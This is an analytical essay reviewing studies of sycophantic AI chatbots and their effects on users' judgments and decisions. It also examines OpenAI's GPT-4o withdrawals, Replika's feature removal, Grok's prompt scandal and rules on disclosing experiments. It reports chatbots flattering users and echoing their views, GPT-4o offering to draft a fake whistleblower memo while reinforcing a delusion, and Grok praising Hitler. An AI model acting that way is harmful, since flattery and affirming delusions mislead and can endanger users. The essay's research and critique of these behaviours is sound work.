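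The tone of the reply made no significant difference to either rating, so making a flattering chatbot sound less friendly probably wouldn't solve the problem. Labeling the reply as AI didn't help either. People trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants rated the sycophantic version's replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the live experiment they were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" even though it only repeated their own view.

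The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference in ratings came from the sycophantic chatbot and how much from the critical one. If participants would have rated themselves 5.2 without any advice, the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the critical one lowered their rating by a point. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference.

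Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 1,099 people used either a sycophantic or a neutral AI to consider conflicts with other people. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that the critical chatbot may have caused a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, though it isn't a direct retest, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

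### Decisions with and without a chatbot

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money and how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, a baseline chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

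The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favor. They measured this as

$$\Delta\text{polarization} = \beta_{\text{up}} - \beta_{\text{down}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{up}}$ is the chatbot's effect on people who were leaning toward the higher choice, and $\beta_{\text{down}}$ is its effect on those leaning toward the lower one. Suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean toward generosity give $2 and the others give $1. If a chatbot changes these amounts to $1.90 and $1.10, the effects are −$0.10 and +$0.10, and the gap between the groups shrinks by $0.20.

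The baseline chatbot had this kind of effect, lowering the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raising those of people leaning down by 0.103. Together, these shifts narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap of about 1.03. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap instead.

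The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. But the other 38 percent may have included things people had overlooked. Participants also made smaller errors (by 0.12 standard deviations) on questions with a right answer, which suggests that they learned something.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77 percent and most of the benefit disappeared. The gap shrank by only 0.033 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. People were more certain of their answers than with the baseline chatbot. Their accuracy improved less, though this difference wasn't always statistically significant.

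Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 opening messages to 54 other models. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but about 65 percent were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the modified one. The researchers conclude that existing models aren't sycophantic enough to polarize people's choices.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. A model's reply to one message about an investment doesn't show much about how it behaves an hour into a conversation about someone's marriage. The comparison also presumably left out HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn almost a year earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves say sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or ego.

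### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies found that more sycophancy moves people toward what they already think. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the more sycophantic chatbot moved choices toward people's initial leaning by an average of about 0.09 standard deviations more than the baseline chatbot did. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects. Based on its margins of error, the sycophantic chatbot raised people's sense of being in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and reduced their willingness to repair the conflict by roughly 0.26.

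The choice of comparison probably explains much of this difference. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of users with one that disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots that both tended to agree with users, so their effects on users were likely to be more similar.

The tasks also differed. Someone who may have wronged a friend has a self-image to protect, and the chatbot has heard only one side of the story. An investor has less pride at stake and can learn something useful from the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions were mostly questions like how to share money with a stranger, and none involved people judging their own past behavior.

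Finally, many of the 30 decisions involved real money, so participants had a reason to listen to good arguments against their first idea. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked about feelings and intentions, and people lose nothing by saying they won't apologize. Neither kind of measure is better for every purpose, since whether someone feels in the right matters a great deal in a marriage, even when no money is involved.

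Even when a question has a right answer, though, chatbots don't always help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Given 2, 4 and 6, many people guess that the numbers must go up by two. They then test only examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10 and 12, and never learn that any rising numbers would do. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study shows that using AI may strengthen this habit of looking only for confirmation.

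### Whether users want more flattery

The two studies also seem to disagree about demand for sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and enjoyable each conversation was and whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, a choice that was binding for a few of them. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, but this difference wasn't significant at the usual 5 percent level.

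Other experiments help reconcile these results. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. More than half (54.6 percent) said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they weren't more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

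Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range by having 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT‑5.4‑mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default, which was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark, the default version gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time.

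| Study | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's actions | Approves about as often as commercial models | More sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Affirms the user's views | More sycophantic, by a majority |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | Default |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
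| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to ChatGPT | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Less sycophantic, slightly |

Approval seems to rise with sycophancy up to about the level of ordinary commercial chatbots and then level off. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was less flattering than most real products, because a second AI step removed any validating language from its replies. If this pattern is right, developers have little to gain from making their chatbots more flattering. But they would lose approval by making them much more candid, so they have a reason to keep the current level of flattery.

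HH doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since test users preferred it even though OpenAI's staff considered it too flattering. Those users may have liked its other improvements. People may also enjoy extra flattery more in their own conversations than in a researcher's task.

It is also unclear what people disliked about the objective chatbot. Naveed and Fain told it to be respectful, but participants still found it less respectful than the others. They may have disliked that it disagreed or how it disagreed. Developers would want to know which, because they could make a candid chatbot kinder without making it less honest.

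Averages also combine people who want opposite things. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users were annoyed by the constant praise and wanted ChatGPT to just answer the question. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, looked for affirming replies. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, but a version that looks neutral on average could still please one group and drive away the other.

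### Political views

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants said how much they supported gun control and how certain they were before they were randomly assigned. This let the researchers measure how far each person moved from their starting point. They concluded that sycophantic chatbots may create "echo chambers" that make people more extreme and overconfident.

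The evidence is weaker for ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in this study had no effect on political attitudes, and that the deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable ones only sometimes shifted them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, and that rate did not clearly differ among the four versions of the chatbot. Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version but only 3.6 percent with the default. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the evidence for differences among the versions became borderline. A chatbot's candor may therefore have less effect on whether people change their opinions than on whether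 some of them become less sure.

Researchers can use the same method to test for political slant by looking for a different pattern. Suppose half of the participants support a ban on single-use plastics and half oppose it. A sycophantic chatbot might raise support by 5 points among supporters and lower it by 5 among opponents, leaving the average unchanged. A chatbot slanted toward the ban might raise support by 5 points in both groups, which would change the average but not the gap between the groups. A developer that tracked only average opinion would therefore miss the sycophancy.

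A policy about honesty can also shift average opinion without any political intention. The statements in Naveed and Fain's study called for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Compared with the default chatbot, the objective one moved people 0.36 points toward disagreeing with these statements. It may have been biased against the policies, but a chatbot that questioned whatever people said would have had the same effect if most participants agreed with the statements at the start.

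### What these experiments miss

In all of these experiments, the researchers largely decided how much people used the chatbot. Conversations in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* lasted at most four minutes, and those in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment lasted eight turns. In such studies, researchers can ask people whether they would come back, but can't observe whether they do. If a flattering chatbot has a small effect in each conversation and also makes people talk to it twice as often, an experiment with a fixed number of conversations could miss half the total effect.

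In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks, even though it didn't remember earlier conversations. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they weren't significantly more certain of their own views. Nobody knows whether these differences would grow or fade over a year, or how they would change if the chatbot remembered everything the user had told it.

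These experiments are also far too small to study rare, severe harm. Suppose a chatbot causes a mental health crisis in one of every 10,000 users over three months. An experiment with 1,400 people would probably include no cases. Researchers would need about 160,000 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate, according to the rule of thumb for sample sizes.

Ethics also limits these experiments, since researchers can't knowingly encourage a vulnerable person's delusions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that they focused on relatively low-stakes conflicts to minimize distress. That was the right decision, but it means the results can't show what happens to someone like the ChatGPT user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

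### The experiment a developer could run

A developer could fill most of these gaps by adding surveys to the tests it already runs. For an update like HH, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Invite a random sample of users to join a study of how ChatGPT affects their opinions and decisions. Tell them that they may get different versions, but not which one they have.
2. Before assigning versions, ask each person about a plan or disagreement they are dealing with and how sure they are about it. Add some factual questions with known answers.
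3. Randomly assign the people who answer to the current version, the new candidate or a more candid variant of the candidate. Let them keep their accounts and history and use the chatbot as much as they like.
4. Repeat the questions after one week, four weeks and three months. At the end, also ask whether they regret any decision they made with the chatbot's help.
5. If the candidate goes out to everyone, keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version and continue the surveys in both groups.

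A developer could use the schedule already tested in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, which surveyed participants at the start, after each conversation, every week and at the end. About 84 percent of the participants assigned to a chatbot completed all 12 conversations. They were paid, so a developer that relied on unpaid volunteers would probably see more people drop out.

At the same completion rate, a developer would have to start with about 10,800 people per group, or roughly 32,500 in total, to end with the 9,100 or so per group calculated earlier for an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. If 2 percent of people accept the invitation, it would have to invite about 1.6 million users.

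The analysis should compare each person with their own starting point, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, because an overall average can hide polarization. For the café planners, the developer would check whether doubtful people became more doubtful and confident people more confident. The analysis should also compare certainty with accuracy on the factual questions.

The surveys would still be too small to catch rare crises, so the developer would also need to search conversations for them automatically and stop the test early if one version produced clearly more dangerous conversations. No user would need to be given a version more flattering than the one the company was already considering releasing.

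The last step would be to compare the effects on beliefs with the effects on return visits and ratings. If a candidate like HH improved both of those measures but left people more certain of false claims, the developer would have to choose knowingly between those gains and the accuracy of users' beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI could plausibly say that it didn't know how much harm the flattery would do. A company with these results couldn't say that, so its decision to release or withhold the update would be much stronger evidence of what it values.

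## What withdrawals and removals show from outside

Outsiders can't run that experiment on ordinary ChatGPT users, but a developer sometimes changes a chatbot for everyone overnight. Outsiders can then compare what users wrote, or how the chatbot answered, before and after the change. The developer's decision to make or undo the change is also evidence of whose complaints it takes seriously.

### Comparing before with after

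The simplest estimate is the average after the change minus the average before it:

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}} = \text{effect of the change} + \text{effect of everything else that happened}$$

Unlike in an A/B test, nobody stays on the old version, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened anyway.

One way to do this is an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the data on each side of the date:

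$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t - T)D_t + e_t$$

Here $t$ is the day, $T$ is the day of the change, $D_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and $e_t$ is noise. The old trend is $b$, the sudden jump is $c$, and the change in the trend is $d$.

The old trend can matter a lot. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose by about 0.116 percentage points a week. Comparing the 100 days before an arbitrary date with the 100 days after it would therefore show an increase of about 1.7 points, even if OpenAI had changed nothing that day.

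A trend line can't separate the effect of a change from the effects of later events. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, over a long period after ChatGPT's launch, posts to Reddit communities that answer factual questions rose 24 percent relative to other communities. But during that period, Google licensed Reddit's content and began putting AI summaries in its search results. Other changes like these could have hidden a decline caused by ChatGPT, but to hide one of 8.3 percent, the smallest in earlier studies of Reddit, they would have had to increase relative posting by about 35 percent (1.24 / 0.917 ≈ 1.35).

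Even the date of a change can be uncertain. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a petition platform that tested an AI feature for about six months before its full launch. The researchers didn't know how the tested feature differed from the launched one, so they used the start of the test as the date of the change. ChatGPT updates are also hard to date because some users get them early through A/B tests.

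A removal also changes who posts. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and in a normal week 100 of them post, 20 to complain. Then the company removes a model, newspapers cover it, and 300 members who rarely post come to complain. The share of posters who complain rises from 20 percent to 80 percent (320 of 400), but only about 3 percent of members have complained. The other 97 percent might be angry, pleased or unaware of the removal.

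### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Luka makes Replika, an AI companion app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened after Italy's data protection authority issued an order on February 3, 2023, that Luka stop processing Italians' data. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, the regulator objected that children were getting unsuitable replies and that the app had no age check. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. It tightened age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, in every country. After the change, companions that used to flirt with users told them "let's change the subject".

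De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the removal, and found that it set off mourning and worse mental health. A regulator's concern about children seems to have prompted the removal, rather than existing unhappiness among users, which makes cause and effect easier to separate.

Still, the posts came from a community that was discussing its own distress. Moderators sensibly posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, but this may also have prompted more people to describe how bad they felt. De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These users were recruited from Reddit communities about Replika, so the result applies to enthusiasts rather than typical users. The researchers don't claim otherwise, and they also ran controlled experiments because the posts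 alone couldn't establish cause.

The removal took away erotic role-play and also changed the voice users knew. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, a researcher describes how certain words triggered corporate-sounding scripts, some with a legal tone. An A/B test could have separated the effects of the two changes by having some companions decline in their usual voice. The result would have been useful to Luka, which could have kept the restriction and changed only the wording.

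Luka's motive is harder to determine. According to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artists memorial*, the company never officially announced the change, so outsiders had to infer the reason from the timing. If Luka was responding to the Italian order, it put avoiding a threatened fine in one country ahead of the wishes of paying adults everywhere else.

On March 24, Luka let users who had signed up before February 1 restore their old companions. Six days earlier, Reuters had published *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), about users such as Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who had spent three years in a relationship with a Replika he called Lily Rose. The dates are consistent with Luka responding to its users' distress, to the press or to cancellations.

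Luka returned erotic role-play only to existing users, some of whom had paid about $70 for a year or $300 for life. If it had decided solely on whether the feature was safe for adults, it could have offered it to all adult users or to none. The cutoff seems to reflect a sense of obligation to existing customers, a wish to keep their money, or both.

Researchers could also have used the cutoff to compare people who joined in the last days of January with people who joined in the first days of February. The two groups were probably much alike, but only the earlier one got the old companions back. Surveying both at the same time would have avoided most of the problems with news and trends.

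### The removal of GPT‑4o in August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT‑4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT‑4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation, which many users didn't find funny. One student told Altman that GPT‑5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT‑4o for paying users, and Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said the company would watch how many people used GPT‑4o before deciding when to retire it.

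Studies of the protest give widely different estimates of how many posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT‑4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers 150 posts from the first 48 hours, over 90 percent of them from X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. Wu studied the same hashtag in many languages over eight months.

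| Study | Posts analyzed | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese | 74 | 78% |
| Naito, English | 76 | 38% |
| Lai | 1,482 | 27% |
| Wu | 57,419 | 15% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the variation. Naito put each post into one main category, while Lai allowed several. Wu counted a post only if it gave trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model. Naito attributes the gap between languages to culture, since Japanese users more often described losing a partner and English speakers more often joked or protested. That may be right, but the gap could also reflect which Japanese and English speakers happened to be posting about ChatGPT that weekend.

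These figures don't show what share of ChatGPT users were attached to GPT‑4o. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so even Wu's group would be fewer than one in 100,000. Both researchers searched for a protest slogan, which leaves out nearly everyone who liked GPT‑5 or didn't notice the change. They also had no posts from before the protest for comparison, so they can describe the complaints but not measure the effect of the removal.

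Users complained about more than the loss of warmth. Lai found that 13 percent of posts described relying on GPT‑4o for work or other practical tasks, and about half of those also expressed attachment. Others objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief didn't follow this pattern. Lai suggests that taking away choice turned private disappointment into political protest. That is plausible, but the result rests on about 16 posts, and people who write "forced" may be more inclined to write about rights.

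Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a broader sample because they included posts that praised a model. Around GPT‑5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst change for any OpenAI release they studied. Users complained about the forced upgrade and about broken writing and coding workflows. After GPT‑5.1 came out in November, much of the anger faded, but users weren't especially enthusiastic.

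Anthropic's users can serve as a rough comparison group. The company released Claude 4.1 two days before GPT‑5, and negative posts about it rose by 6.4 points. If something that summer had made Reddit users more negative about all chatbots, GPT‑5's own effect might be closer to 4 points than 10. But the comparison isn't clean, because bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse that August gave its users their own reasons to complain. So the 10.3 points are a poor estimate of the effect of removing GPT‑4o, although the posts themselves leave little doubt that the removal angered people.

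In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and used an interrupted time series to examine the community's mood and topics around GPT‑5's release. They also surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes made by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends, their online community or the public.

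The researchers built the Reddit sample from the community's highest-scoring and newest posts, then added more posts by the same users. They collected the sample between October and December, so the newest posts all came from after the release, while posts from before the release were more likely to be popular. A change in mood between the two periods could partly reflect this difference in sampling.

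Studying a longer period doesn't necessarily help. Naito stopped after 48 hours because OpenAI was changing GPT‑5 without documenting the changes, so posts from later weeks might have been reactions to a different chatbot.

### Testing the old and new models side by side

After OpenAI restored GPT‑4o, researchers could make a better comparison by giving both models the same conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Kimi K2 play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or grand pseudoscientific ideas. They tested each model with 14 opening messages through both the ChatGPT website and the API, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the website messages by hand and scored every reply for behaviors such as sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, pushing back and suggesting outside help.

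On the website, GPT‑4o scored about three times as high as GPT‑5 for harmful behaviors. GPT‑4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo for a user worried about tampered vaccines, then suggested adding a fake official denial. GPT‑5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT‑4o did so mostly near the beginning, while GPT‑5 did so more as the conversation got worse, when the user presumably needs it more.

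GPT‑4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviors through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. One possible reason is that the website wasn't always using GPT‑4o. Wu reports that in late September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October. If they tested the website at about the same time, some of the replies they credited to GPT‑4o may have come from a newer model, in which case the real gap between GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 would be larger than they measured.

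GPT‑5 also seemed to change. In August, an earlier project, Spiral-Bench, gave GPT‑5 the same 14 openings through the API and found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse, although the API still used the same name for the model. With only 14 conversations in each test, the exact ratios are uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a complete reversal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the improvement from GPT‑4o to GPT‑5 followed intense criticism and lawsuits. Their results show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less likely to encourage delusions, but not whether it did so because of the harm, the criticism or the lawsuits.

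### The retirement of GPT‑4o in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates could be about 100,000 people. It also said it had taken the demand for warmth into account in GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was.

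The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT‑4o's popularity among people who could use it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and made GPT‑5 the default. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. The figure also counts daily users, so it would include someone who talked to GPT‑4o twice a week only on the days they did so. Even so, most people who could choose GPT‑4o evidently didn't.

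In Wu's data, #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement, above their August level, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Two weeks' notice hadn't prevented a protest, though the movement had also had six months to organize. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent called for continued access to GPT‑4o, and only about 1 percent called for compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are rough, because Wu used GPT‑4o mini to classify the posts and hadn't finished checking its reliability.

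### Grok's published instructions

Outsiders have to infer OpenAI's intentions for GPT‑4o from the model's behavior, but they could read some of xAI's intentions for Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on Elon Musk's social network X.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorization to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts, but didn't say who was responsible.

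In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line. A few days later, the company blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. Those instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, keep replies engaging, and not be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI said they had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values in some cases.

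The wording of these instructions shows what they favored, even without an A/B test. Telling Grok not to fear offending people is an explicit value choice, and asking it to be engaging is close to what a developer rewards when it trains on user reactions. The July change also matched a June complaint by Grok's owner, Elon Musk, that it was parroting mainstream media. Musk's objections seem to have mattered before the change, and the public's only afterward.

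But a published prompt may not include everything a model has been told. xAI didn't disclose the old instructions it blamed until after the scandal, so people who had read Grok's public prompt hadn't seen them. Readers also can't tell from an instruction how the model will interpret it. The line about politically incorrect claims contained no instruction to praise Hitler, and xAI clearly didn't want that result once the public saw it.

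Reddit posts would have been a poor substitute for the prompts, because the posts show that users were divided but not what xAI had told Grok to do. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that around the release of Grok 3 in February 2025, the share of positive posts rose by 4.2 percentage points and the share of negative ones by 8.0, while the number of posts grew from 331 to 1,839. Users were arguing about Musk and censorship as well as the model.

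### Whose complaints count

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT‑4o, then the default for everyone, because it flattered people too much. In August, after people complained that GPT‑5 was too cold, OpenAI restored GPT‑4o as an option for paying users but kept the less flattering GPT‑5 as the default. A company could consistently make both decisions if it believed that flattery is a bad default but that adults who prefer a warmer chatbot should be able to have one. The decisions alone therefore don't show that OpenAI simply does what the loudest users want.

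That is harder to defend because OpenAI did not consider GPT‑4o harmless. OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT‑4o was more sycophantic than GPT‑5, and later in August it listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT‑5's improvements. It kept selling access to a model it believed was worse in these respects, and the people most likely to choose that model were those already attached to it. Removing it suddenly could also have hurt them, but that risk justifies a few weeks' notice better than it justifies six more months of access.

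The table compares three possible motives with what the companies did.

| Decision | Protecting users | Avoiding bad publicity | Keeping subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luka removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | Fits for children, less well for adults | Fits, along with avoiding a fine | Doesn't fit |
| Luka restores it for existing users, March 2023 | Fits if the loss caused distress | Fits | Fits |
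| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update, April 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly, since test users liked it |
| xAI removes Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| OpenAI restores GPT‑4o, August 2025 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits, since only paying users got it |
| OpenAI switches models in sensitive chats, September 2025 | Fits | Fits if it feared more reports of harm | Doesn't fit |
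| OpenAI retires GPT‑4o, February 2026 | Fits | Fits poorly, given the protest | Fits, since few people still used it |

Publicity could explain almost every row in the table, but this is partly because outsiders rarely hear about a reversal that nobody complained about. A company that often withdrew bad versions quietly would look to them as if it acted only under pressure. Quieter reversals do happen, as in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of o4‑mini after its own monitoring found a problem.

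The publicity explanation can also become too flexible to test. OpenAI faced angry users if it retired GPT‑4o and more reports of harm if it kept the model, so either decision would have looked like an attempt to avoid bad press. The narrower claim that OpenAI gives in to the largest protest is testable, but it fails because the larger protest in February didn't prevent the model's retirement.

Money explains that difference fairly well. Even if all 100,000 daily users of GPT‑4o had paid $20 a month and canceled, OpenAI would have lost about $24 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of the nearly $10 billion it had expected from ChatGPT in 2025. In August, when GPT‑4o had just been the default, OpenAI couldn't know how many subscribers it might lose. Altman's promise to watch usage also fits this explanation, although it is reasonable to consider usage when deciding whether to maintain an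 old product.

The September switching is the best evidence that OpenAI would sometimes overrule its paying customers to protect them. It applied even to people who had chosen GPT‑4o, and they objected for months. OpenAI also dropped a planned "adult mode" in March 2026. Lee and colleagues say this was partly because of concerns about emotional attachment and the power of AI companies over users' intimate lives. OpenAI couldn't have made either decision to please subscribers, but it may have made both because it feared lawsuits.

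OpenAI's cancellation figures for the week of August 7 would help determine whether it restored GPT‑4o mainly to keep subscribers or out of concern for the people who missed the model. If few people had canceled or threatened to by the time Altman brought it back, the subscription explanation would be much weaker, whereas a jump in cancellations would make it hard to argue that concern was the main motive.

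## Whether developers should disclose their test results

OpenAI can keep its cancellation figures private, along with nearly everything else it learned from testing HH. A Minnesota law, however, requires social media companies to publish results from their experiments. In August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under rules that let regulators and some researchers ask for such results.

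### Minnesota's rule for social media

The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires social media companies to post a description of every product experiment they have run on 1,000 or more users. The law counts only users in Minnesota, which has about 1.7 percent of the US population, so a test spread evenly across the country would reach the threshold at roughly 60,000 American users.

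The company must describe each version it tested and how that version affected what people viewed or engaged with. It must report these effects for content that users consider high or low quality, content that does or doesn't fit their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules. It doesn't have to report effects on beliefs or moods. If Facebook ran its 2012 experiment on emotional posts again in Minnesota today, it would have to describe the experiment but could leave out whether people wrote more negative words.

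Minnesota law defines a preference more strictly than most chatbot developers do. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions*, a preference must be "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous", and a company can't infer it from time spent, comments or shares. By that standard, users coming back every day wouldn't show that they preferred HH, though a choice between two answers might.

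The rule almost certainly doesn't cover ordinary use of ChatGPT. It applies to services where people create, share and view each other's content for social purposes, while conversations with ChatGPT are usually private. It also excludes search providers. Grok is a harder case because it answers public posts on X, and X fits the definition of a social media platform. If X gave a blunter version of Grok to 1,000 randomly chosen Minnesotans, it might have to publish the experiment.

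Legislators amended the section in 2026 but left the rule on experiments unchanged. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* adds a requirement that, from July 2027, platforms explain how they estimate their users' ages. The same act creates separate rules for children's accounts, but those rules exclude services whose content comes mostly from sources other than users.

### Federal proposals and inquiries

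In 2019, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which would regulate online companies' experiments on their users. Congress hasn't passed it. The original bill applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users a month. It would have banned them from dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. At least every 90 days, a company would also have had to tell users which experiments meant to increase engagement or purchases had included them, and publish a list of those experiments. An independent board would have reviewed the company's behavioral research.

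The bill wasn't limited to social media, so a service of ChatGPT's size would probably have qualified. But the duty to disclose depended on the experiment's purpose. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful, so it could have argued that the HH test was meant to measure usefulness rather than promote engagement. A rule that applied to every test measuring return visits would be harder to avoid.

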